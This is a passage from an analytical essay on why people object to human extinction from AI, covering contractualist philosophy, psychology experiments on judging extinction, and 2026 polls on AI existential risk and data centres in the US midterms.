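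On the contractualist view, if everyone freely and contentedly decided to have no children, the resulting extinction might wrong nobody. A company whose AI killed everyone would wrong each of its victims, for the same reason that any killer does. The misery of Scheffler's infertile world would also count, as a harm to the people living in it. People who will live later can object too, since those living in 2200 will have as much reason as we do to reject a principle that lets others kill them. Contractualist reasons therefore extend beyond grandchildren to anyone who will exist, but not to the people whose births extinction would prevent.

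Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, names the two sides of this disagreement. On an "equivalence view", extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, while on a "further-loss view", the absence of later people is an additional loss. Finneron-Burns holds an equivalence view and Frick a further-loss view, though both reject the idea that we should simply maximise happy lives.

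Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, largely agree with what Frick and Finneron-Burns say in favour of survival, but they argue that nothing in contractualism itself rules out giving weight to people who might never exist. They think anyone who claims that the loss of those lives does not help make extinction wrong needs a further argument. If they are right, contractualists could have a much larger reason to prevent extinction. They would still have the smaller reason, which is enough for a parent worried about AGI in the 2030s.

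### What people spend their money on

Defenders of rapid AI development have doubted whether attachment to humanity is strong enough to matter. They argue from revealed preference, the economist's practice of judging what people value by what they give up to get it. People spend most of their income on themselves and their children and give a little to charity, almost none of it for the survival of the species. If people cared more about humanity than about themselves, these defenders argue, they would save a lot for distant generations.

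The objectors usually grant that people care about humanity to some extent, but deny that this concern outweighs a longer life. The formula for the gamble on superintelligence can show how strong the concern would need to be. Suppose a woman with 40 years left values humanity's continuation after her death as much as *H* years of her own life, and that humanity is safe if nobody builds superintelligence. She would then lose the equivalent of 40 + *H* years in a catastrophe, so the highest risk she should accept falls from *L*/(40 + *L*) to *L*/(40 + *L* + *H*).

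If AI would give her ten more years and *H* is 5, her limit falls from 20% to about 18%. If *H* is 40, it falls to about 11%. But if AI would give her 1,360 more years, an *H* of 40 lowers the limit only from about 97% to 94%. An ordinary attachment to humanity can therefore make a difference when the gain is modest, but it makes hardly any when the gain is enormous, unless she thinks humanity's survival is worth more than any number of years to herself.

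Household budgets are a poor way to measure *H*, because what people spend depends on what they think they can affect. Alexander's break-even rate was $30 million for a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction. At that rate, $1,000 buys a cut of about one in 30 billion. Even if a woman valued humanity's survival at $1 billion, far more than she will ever earn, that cut would be worth about three cents to her. If she spends the $1,000 on a holiday, we learn almost nothing about how much she cares. Most people also assume humanity will go on, so they see no reason to pay for it.

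Helplessness may not be the only reason people spend so little on the species. For about $4,300, the same woman could save a stranger's child through a good charity, and few people do that either, even though their money would plainly make a difference. The reply shows only that we can't tell from people's spending how much they care about the species.

Some objectors instead imagine a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. Most people would surely choose the hundred good years, which shows that they wouldn't preserve the species however much suffering it took. But this choice sets humanity's survival against the torture of everyone alive. It would be more informative to offer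 people the same hundred good years in both futures, with children to follow in only one, and ask how many of those years they would give up to have the children.

A referendum would also be a better test of how much people care whether humanity continues than how they spend their own money. If voters had to decide whether to accept a higher risk of extinction in return for a few more years of life each, their combined votes could at least change the outcome. Some might vote less selfishly than they would act if they had to make the sacrifice alone.

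### Theories people need, or attachments they have

The forum commenter would be wrong if people had to accept the final value of humanity before they could worry about its end, because hardly anyone has heard of final value. Scheffler saw his own work differently, and told his audience that his lectures contained very little they did not, on some level, already know.

Linguists do something similar when they write down the rules of a language. English speakers say "a big red bus" without having learned any rule about the order of adjectives. A linguist who states the rule is describing what they already do, and they don't need her description to keep doing it. If they said "a red big bus" about half the time, even an elegant rule about the order would explain nothing about their speech.

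The same condition applies to the philosophers. If Scheffler has described attachments that ordinary people have, then someone can dread the end of humanity without any theory, and the claim about motives covers the remark about ancestors as well as the one about children. But if most people would feel little in the infertile world once the robots had arrived, he has described only himself and some of his readers. He allows for this by using "we" to mean himself and whoever shares his attitudes, however many they are.

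Frick's account can be tested the same way, because people either do or don't care about humanity as they might care about Venice. Only part of Jonas's account can be tested this way. Parents have the feeling he starts from, but not the metaphysics he needed to show that there must always be people. Finneron-Burns offers a standard for deciding which reasons count. Ordinary people don't apply it when they worry, but nobody has to teach them to object to being killed.

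Even if many people are attached to humanity's survival, that might not be what makes them worry about AGI. Scheffler's evidence for the attachment consists of his own reactions, a novel and a guess about his audience. Psychologists have since asked people outside that audience how bad they think human extinction would be, and why.

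## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99% dead or the one between 99% and 100%. He thought it was the second, because only total extinction ends humanity, but predicted that most people would choose the first. In a summary for the Future of Life Institute, the researcher Stefan Schubert notes that writers had often cited this prediction but nobody had tested it.

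The comparison separates two reasons for thinking extinction is bad. Someone who minds the deaths, like the mother of two, would find the first step far larger because it accounts for almost all of them, while someone who minds the loss of humanity's future, like Frick, would find the second step larger because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

### The step to extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and about 78% said it would. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants averaged 6.0 when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent extinction, and 5.7 when asked whether they had a moral obligation to do so. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51).

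The researchers then put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last (83% in the basic version) then said which difference was greater. As Parfit had predicted, only a minority of them (23%) chose the step to extinction.

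The other 77% may still have cared about the future. In a world of eight billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every death equally will choose the second step only if she thinks the loss of humanity's future is at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. She could care enough about the future to think its loss as bad as four billion deaths and still choose the first. With Parfit's original 99%, the threshold is about 7.8 billion, so the change to 80% probably made it easier to agree with him.

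Four other groups, assigned at random, read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it left people alive but unable to have children. The third added to the basic version a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from the 100% one. In the last version, unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to live for a very long time in a world far happier than today's, after a period of recovery if 80% have died. Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and the basic and last versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who judged the step to extinction greater, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

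| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not used |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not used |
| Kills people, with long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not used |
| Kills people, with a very good future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The researchers chose zebras and sterilisation because they expected participants to feel less strongly for the victims and so focus less on the immediate harm. The results support this fairly well. In Britain, each version roughly doubled the share who chose the step to extinction. In the United States, the zebra result replicated, but the effect of sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. The same team ran all three experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would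 be.

The sterilisation version closely resembles Scheffler's infertile world, but participants only compared the two steps and did not say how they would feel about living in such a world. Most chose the first step even when nobody died. This does not show that Scheffler was wrong, because a participant could find universal infertility as dreadful as he expected and still think that most of the harm had been done once four people in five could not have children.

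### What thinking about the long term changed

The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who chose the step to extinction in both countries. Each participant read only one version, so the increase reflects the effect of different texts on similar groups, not individuals changing their minds. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often fail to consider the long term, and that more of them might agree with Parfit if they reflected carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting quick wrong answers were also somewhat more likely to choose the step to extinction.

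There are more mundane explanations for the reminder's effect. The basic version doesn't mention recovery, so someone who cares a great deal about humanity's future might assume that civilisation would never recover from losing four people in five. She would then choose the first step, because she would think it had already destroyed that future. The reminder would change her answer by correcting this assumption, without changing her values. It also put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold, which hinted fairly strongly at what the researchers had in mind.

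Because the reminder affected people's answers, the answers to the basic version are weak evidence of what people would think after reflection. But even with the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans chose the first step, so its effect doesn't show that most people would come to agree with Parfit.

When the future was described as very good, a majority in all three samples chose the second step. They may have wanted there to be many happy lives. But this version was also the only one to state that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Some participants may have chosen the second step because of that loss, and hardly thought about trillions of happy descendants. Their reason would then be closer to the attachments Scheffler described than to the longtermist concern for total future welfare.

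A conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, describes a more direct attempt to separate the two. Participants preferred a smaller human population that lasts longer, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. If the total number of good lives is the same, someone who cares only about that total has no reason to prefer either, but someone who cares about humanity as Frick's admirer cares about Venice has a reason to prefer the longer future. The result therefore gives Frick's account some empirical support.

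Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% chose the step to extinction in the basic version and 95% chose it in the version where the future was very good. The researchers suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to reducing existential risk, but people who read such a newsletter could also have picked up the judgment after they joined the movement. The motive isn't necessary either, since Nanda works full-time on AI safety and cares much less whether a few survivors rebuild.

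These results support the claim about motives. People with no particular training in philosophy strongly oppose extinction, and most of them seem to be thinking mainly of those it would kill, which doesn't require a view about the distant future. The results give less support to the forum commenter's remark about ancestors, because many people seem to overlook what humanity would lose in the long run until someone mentions it.

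### Bad, but sixth on the list

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to similar questions from two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each sample, between 66% and 70% of people said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, under 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

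The researchers also gave one American sample a list of possible reasons. The reasons for thinking extinction bad that participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two go well beyond the deaths. But a list reminds people of reasons, much as the long-term text did, so these answers are compatible with Schubert's results. People can strongly oppose extinction because of the deaths and also agree, when reminded, that losing future generations would be bad, without treating that loss as the main harm when unprompted.

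If people accept a duty to future generations as soon as they see it on a list, nobody had to argue them into it, so it is an ordinary reason for concern, like love of family, rather than a piece of theory. But it is a much weaker principle than the longtermist's, because someone can accept it and still think that people alive now come first.

In March 2024, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how important it was for society to prioritise them. Healthcare came first, with an average rank of 2.6, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Reducing the risk of human extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3, ahead of only transport (5.9) and car crashes (6.7).

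Participants disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction. The ranks they gave it had a standard deviation of 2.73, the largest for any of the eight issues. Random placement would have given about 2.3. For the spread to be wider than that, many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, so "sixth" describes few of their answers.

People give very different answers when they don't have to choose between priorities. In an earlier sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. Schubert's American participants likewise rated funding for it as somewhat more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care. People can easily call something the top priority when they don't have to consider what it would displace. The forced ranking is probably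 the better guide to their priorities, because governments also have to choose how to spend their budgets.

Participants gave extinction low priority even though they saw it as a real possibility. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. This difference was not statistically significant, and the Chinese sample was small, with 143 people after 59 of the original 202 failed an attention check. Among Americans, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority, the median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese participants set a threshold above their own estimate.

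Those thresholds look very high to anyone who thinks about eight billion deaths, but ranking extinction below healthcare is easier to understand in someone who thinks mainly of her own household. A 5% risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 0.05% a year, close to the lowest death rate Bostrom gives for healthy young adults. That is worth worrying about, but disease is a much greater threat to most families with an elderly parent.

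Coleman and colleagues tried twice to change people's priorities. In the first experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely a risk to all of humanity would have to be before it deserved top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20% to 9.5%. Participants then divided priority between extinction and five current issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. The averages barely differed, at 0.54 for those who had not been asked about the city and 0.64 for those who had.

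In the second experiment, half of the 568 American participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, with practice questions, and were then told to apply it. They learned that even an unlikely risk can deserve priority if enough is at stake. The lesson had no detectable effect on people's thresholds or priorities. But those who took it gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, compared with 12% in the group without the lesson, so more of them thought the risk fell below their own threshold.

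The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be "relatively fixed", that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or that they may already have been reasoning that way. The two control groups give some reason to doubt that priorities are fixed. Both consisted of Americans from the same online panel, two months apart, but the first experiment's control group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (0.54) and the second's leaned towards current issues (−0.68). That gap is more than ten times the effect of either intervention. Participants in the first experiment had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it struck, which may have shifted their answers.

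These results weaken the claim about priority, at least as an account of what ordinary people conclude. Most of them have the ordinary reasons and still don't put extinction first. They may be wrong, but a philosopher who thinks so would need to argue for it. The results also give little support to the claim about understanding. Coleman and colleagues did not test whether participants could explain how a catastrophe would unfold, but people with a clear idea of this probably wouldn't cut their estimate by more than half after a short lesson in multiplication.

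### Descendants, ancestors and letters to the future

Psychologists have tested, mostly using climate change, whether thoughts of one's descendants and ancestors, like those the forum commenter appealed to, increase concern for distant harms.

*Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (Agneman, Henriks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,615 adults in Sweden. Half of them first reported how many children they had or planned to have, learned how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years, and divided imaginary resources between people living today and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500. They then rated four climate policies that would raise their cost of living. Their support was about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale (15% of a standard deviation) than among people who rated the policies first.

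Everyone in the first group did both tasks, so the effect could come from learning about their descendants or from dividing the resources. Agneman and colleagues found an effect among women and nonbinary participants but none among men. This gender difference was not statistically significant for policy support, so it may be due to chance. On average, participants gave the largest share to people living today and less to those living at each later date.

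*Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger American experiment, which assigned 3,175 people to one of five such prompts or to a control group that described its daily routine. The first group wrote a letter to a person born that year, explaining what the writer could do to give that person a sustainable future. The second wrote about the legacy they wanted to leave, and the third about sacrifices past generations had made and how they themselves had benefited. The fourth read 385 words from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, and the fifth watched a one-minute video about preserving the Grand Canyon.

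The table gives the effects of the first four prompts in standard deviations, with "n.s." for those that were not statistically significant. An effect of 0.2 is small. With an effect that size, a random person from the prompted group would score higher than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time.

| Prompt | Felt responsibility to future generations | Support for climate policies | Donation to a tree-planting charity |
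|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to someone born today | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| One's own legacy | 0.21 | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Sacrifices of past generations | 0.22 | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Longtermist text | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 (n.s.) |

The letter did best, and it was the only prompt that raised donations, by 49 cents out of a possible $10. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar letter in 63 countries, and Syropoulos and colleagues regard those results as encouraging. But the letter task practically asks participants to promise to help the climate, so it is unsurprising that they expressed more support afterwards. The letter group was also the smallest, with 478 people against 552 in the control group, perhaps because some participants quit when they saw the task. If those who quit cared less about the climate,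 the true effect is smaller than the measured one.

The legacy exercise came from an earlier study by Lisa Zaval and colleagues, who found that it raised both donations and support for climate policies. Syropoulos and colleagues replicated neither result, although people who did the exercise reported somewhat stronger intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways. In *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, a study of 988 Americans by Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), participants who wrote about their legacy reported stronger intentions and offered larger donations than those who explained how to make scrambled eggs. Older people responded no more than younger ones. Zaval worked on both this study and the original, and the instructions in this one asked how participants would benefit "the environment or other people" after their deaths. Mentioning the environment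 may partly explain the results.

The commenter's remark about ancestors resembles the prompt about past sacrifices. That prompt made people feel more responsible to future generations but had almost no effect on the policies they supported or the money they gave. The longtermist text had a smaller effect on felt responsibility but slightly raised support for climate policies. Syropoulos and colleagues compared each prompt with the control group, not with one another, so it would be rash to conclude that philosophy works better than gratitude. Still, a page of moral argument had some effect on ordinary readers, which is some evidence against the view that such arguments are useless outside seminars.

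None of these small effects is strong evidence against the claim that parents fear for their children. The experiments tested whether people's feelings for their family and forebears can extend to strangers born decades or centuries from now, and it seems that they can, a little, with prompting. A parent's fear of AGI depends on extending those feelings to strangers only if the danger is far off.

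Syropoulos and colleagues also reanalysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. In every country except Latvia, more than half agreed that society needs reforms to benefit future generations, even if that means some sacrifices now. Concern for later generations therefore seems common well outside the United States and Britain. But the question didn't say what the sacrifices would be or who would make them, which made it easy to agree.

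Hardly any of this research is about AI. The catastrophe in Schubert's experiments has no stated cause, and Coleman's experiments on priorities mention AI only in a list of examples, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is about AI, but its survey covered how likely a catastrophe was and how high a priority it should be, not what would make it bad. Also, most participants in the experiments were paid volunteers from online panels, who spent a few minutes answering questions about imaginary disasters.

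How people judge extinction could depend a good deal on its cause. If AI killed everyone, a company would probably have built it for profit, and the machines might keep running afterwards. People may find that worse than extinction by an asteroid because someone is to blame, or slightly better because something humans made would survive.

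## How many people say they worry, and how much it weighs

Opinion pollsters ask specifically about a catastrophe caused by AI, and they survey samples meant to represent whole populations. In September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But in November, just after the midterm elections, only 1% of voters told another that AI had driven their vote.

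Both figures may be right, because they measure different things. Prompted concern is worry that people report when a question names the danger. Stated probability is how likely they say the danger is, in words or as a percentage. Salience is how readily they raise an issue unprompted or let it decide their vote. Without contradicting himself, a man could tell a pollster that he is very concerned about house fires, put the chance of one in his own home at 1%, and never mention fire when a friend asks what is on his mind.

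### Concern when the question names the danger

Questions about concern give the highest figures. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Because of the words "could potentially", someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still answer that she is somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are probably a better guide to how many people feel real alarm.

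Journalists tend to add the two groups together and choose a stronger word. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) applies "fear" to the whole 73%, though nearly half of them had picked the milder answer. Two weeks earlier, Public First had polled Americans for Politico on how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, or 63% in all. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covers the same poll, but only 37% rated the risk above moderate, and people can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling terror.

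CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people misusing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers, and most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. As in some of Coleman's surveys, people could rate a goal highly without ranking it against the others.

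In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 73%, from three and a half years later, isn't directly comparable because that question was about AI potentially threatening the human race's survival. That is a much less definite event than the end of the human race, and some people would worry about the first and not the second. Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when YouGov did this, concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely moved among conservatives. Unless moderates have become less worried, the national total has probably risen, though by much less than the 27 points between the two polls.

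Fewer pollsters have asked about this outside the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey from early November 2026 that asked Russian adults whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Of the respondents, 59% called the fears justified (about 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather"), while 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% couldn't say. The question offered both views, so respondents couldn't endorse the fears simply by agreeing with the question. But people can call a fear justified without feeling it, and AI could escape human control without killing anyone.

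The two surveys also show opposite age patterns. In the Russian survey, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In YouGov's American poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. The questions differ, but any explanation of the American pattern that relies on something common to all young people, such as having longer left to live, also has to account for the Russian pattern.

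Most of these questions don't specify who would suffer. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it so for themselves. At least 24.5% of the sample therefore thought AI was that risky for society but not for themselves. Since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too, these people were probably either thinking of other harms, such as fake news or unemployment in other people's trades, or hadn't considered what the risk meant for them. Either way, they don't fit the forum commenter's picture of people who see that AI could kill their children.

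### How likely people say it is

How worried people are doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Even the most common answer roughly meets the 1% that Nanda thought was enough to support most effective altruist conclusions.

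People don't seem to hold these numbers very firmly. The Americans in Coleman's study gave a median of 5% for extinction this century from any cause. That is a third of the other survey's figure for AI alone, yet AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. The two surveys had different participants, so no individual contradicted themselves, but YouGov found a milder version of the same pattern within one sample. Early in a second poll in April 2023, 43% were concerned about the human race ending. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and larger shares were concerned about nuclear weapons and pandemics. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. This probably happens because a named cause gives people something to picture.

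Answers given in words are no easier to compare. In the same YouGov poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% said the same of an act of God. Three years later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the American magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. Concern was rising over that period, so the gap between the polls probably comes mainly from differences in wording and sample, not from a fall in belief.

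The answers also depend on the period people have in mind. When YouGov asked about human extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand. Politico asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, in The Express Tribune's wording. A respondent who answers "likely" with the year 2600 in mind isn't necessarily afraid for her children.

### What people raise and where they rank it

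In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". After weighting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids and other cosmic events. About 9% would name AI, slightly fewer than would name natural disasters such as earthquakes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, had asked Americans and Dutch people a similar question, and 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI.

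When YouGov gave British people a list in 2023 and let them pick up to three causes, 17% picked AI. The list probably had a larger effect than the rise from 9% to 17% suggests, because people chose only about two items from it but nearly always wrote down three of their own when asked an open question. As a share of all answers, AI rose from about 3% to more than 8%. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find the danger plausible once someone mentions it, or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly. If embarrassment explains much of the gap, the open question understates how many people worry about AI.

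The open question does not measure worry very directly. It mentions extinction, so it can't show how often people think about extinction unprompted. It also asks only for the likeliest causes, and someone who thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all likelier than AI might still worry a lot about AI. The British survey is also more than two years old, and AI has been in the news a great deal since.

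In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves 2% of voters who did both, or about 7% of those who expect extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two, which is about 4% of the whole sample. Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

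Those shares come from subtracting rounded percentages, and rounding matters a lot when the difference is only 2 points. The 27 could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5, and the 25 anything from 24.5 to 25.5, so the true overlap could be between 1% and 3% of voters. Between 4% and 11% of believers would then rank AI in their top two issues, making them anywhere from half as likely as other voters to do so to about three times as likely. In either case, roughly nine in ten people who think AI extinction is likely would rank two other issues above AI.

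The same subtraction shows that about two-thirds of the voters who rank AI high, 4 of the 6 points, did not say that extinction was likely. They presumably care about AI for other reasons, and jobs are an obvious candidate. If the share of voters naming AI doubled, a politician might easily mistake concern about unemployment for concern about extinction.

Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears lets us compare fears about AI with private worries. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the 2026 edition was the first with questions specifically about AI, and two AI fears entered the top ten. AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and AI harming the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7%. Almost the same shares feared that someone they loved would fall seriously ill (51.8%) or die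 (50.6%).

The survey counts how many people fear each thing, and people who tick the same box may feel very differently, so the results don't mean that Americans dread AI as much as losing a child. A mother who is "very afraid" of both AI's effect on politics and her son's death would accept the political harm if it kept him safe. The two AI fears in the top ten are also about how the country is governed and whether its people can earn a living, not about death.

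### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 offered a different measure of salience, since voters had to decide what mattered to them. In exit polls, 23% of respondents told NBC News that data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% said they were a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the issue as "AI data centers". On either wording, the 56% were judging buildings that use a lot of power and water and may be going up near their homes, rather than AI itself.

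It is hard to know how much of that answer is about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having data centres built in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life, 13% a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility bills. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) claims that voters worry about data centres mainly because they may raise electricity prices, which could be right, but the survey does not clearly support it. CBS News finds that voters' views of data centres are connected with their views of AI. But the 13% who expressed distrust had not necessarily said anything about human survival, and the respondent quoted as an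 example wanted AI better regulated and proven safe before it was deployed on a massive scale.

When other pollsters made voters choose one issue, the figures were much lower. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last with 1%, according to its founder Brent Buchanan in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Reason argues that 3% is still a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centres adds to the anger about prices that topped the same poll. Both points are fair, but they concern data centres as part of the cost of living.

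Although the exit poll surveyed people who had just voted, it is closer to a measure of prompted concern than of salience. Pollsters named the issue and asked how much it had counted, and a voter can easily answer "a major factor". The table compares the main results, with pollsters' own words in quotation marks where the published accounts give them.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
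|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Early April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
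| CBS News | Published September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | A majority worry |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Russian Field | 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Whether fears of AI escaping human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |
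| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI extinction is likely; their two top issues | 27% likely; 6% name AI |
| Rethink Priorities | 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% name AI |
| NBC News | October 2026 | US voters | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
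| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | US midterm voters | How much data centres counted in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Cygnal | November 2026 | US voters | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

### How far the wording pushes the answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey question suggests, which could inflate every figure for prompted concern. YouGov's second poll in 2023 gives a rough idea of the size of this bias, because it covered AI alongside eight other possible causes of human extinction. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, 31% about a worldwide inability to have children, and one in ten about all nine causes. Some of them may sincerely fear aliens, but when 25% say they are concerned about an alien invasion, the 46% for AI includes a fair number of people who would say they were concerned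 about almost anything. People were still telling the dangers apart, as AI came fifth of the nine, below nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%), and above asteroids (37%).

The order of questions can also push people towards an answer. In YouGov's first poll, just before the question on concern, people read about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics complained, YouGov asked about the letter after asking about concern, dropped the question on intelligence, and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race. One in ten said so, but 46% were again concerned. YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects of two changes might have cancelled out. Still, the second poll is fairly good evidence that the first result did not depend on frightening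 people beforehand.

YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the open letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 330 people answered each version, and chance alone can easily produce a seven-point difference between groups that small, so the experiment rules out a large effect of wording but not a modest one.

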